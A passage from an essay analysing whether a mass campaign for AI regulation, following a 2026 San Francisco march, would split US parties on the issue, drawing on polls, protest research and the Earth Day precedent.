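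It is also unclear whether the San Francisco march prompted the open letter that AI company employees published in July 2026. The march and the Hugging Face incident both happened that month, and either could have encouraged people to sign. But employees see the technology's problems at work and might have written the letter without any march. The signatories have leverage that marchers lack, because a laboratory would struggle to replace many of its researchers at once. If they are prepared to leave, their letter is more like a mild strike threat than a petition.

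### Would a mass campaign polarize the issue?

The case for a mass campaign is that most people already support regulating AI but don't treat it as a priority. The movement may therefore not need to persuade the public, which is difficult. It mainly needs officials to treat the issue as important, and protest has a better record of getting issues discussed than of getting laws passed. The parties are also less divided on AI than on many other subjects, and legislators who haven't taken a position can still respond to pressure without contradicting themselves. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue.

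The opposing argument is that attention could end this agreement. Suppose a campaign raises support for regulation from 77 to 90 percent among Democrats and lowers it from 53 to 40 percent among Republicans. If the two groups are the same size, a national poll would still show 65 percent support. But most Republican voters would now oppose regulation, and a Republican legislator who had been free to support it would risk losing her next primary. If a bill needs votes from both parties, the movement would be worse off.

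There are early signs of such a split. Irreplaceable's partners include the Women's March and other groups on the left. On the conservative site Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) put the word "protests" in quotation marks in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. Verasight found that Democrats worry most about jobs while Republicans see more benefits in AI. If voters come to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause, the movement could make progress under the new Democratic majority in Congress but lose it when that majority ends.

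Avoiding protest wouldn't necessarily keep the parties from splitting over AI, however, because politicians can divide the public on an issue without protests. President Trump and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, have already argued that regulation could end the American lead in AI. Candidates campaigned on data centres in November, and lobbyists are spending more.

Large-scale participation has also coincided with agreement between the parties. Five months after millions of people took part in the first Earth Day, the Senate passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 without a single vote against it. This shows that a mass movement doesn't have to polarize an issue immediately, though environmental policy did become partisan in later decades. Gethin and Pons found effects close to zero after most waves of protest, and so no clear backlash. But most of their opinion data covered only the weeks around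 each wave, too short a period to detect a gradual split between the parties.

The evidence slightly favours campaigning, mainly because Republican politicians are already being pulled away from regulation while most Republican voters still support it. The danger of making the issue partisan is greater for a campaign that recruits only through left-wing groups. An AI movement could reduce it by asking for rules that Republicans already support and by recruiting in conservative areas, where opponents of data centres are possible allies. Sympathetic Republican legislators would need to hear from those constituents, because they are unlikely to learn much about their own voters from a crowd in San Francisco.
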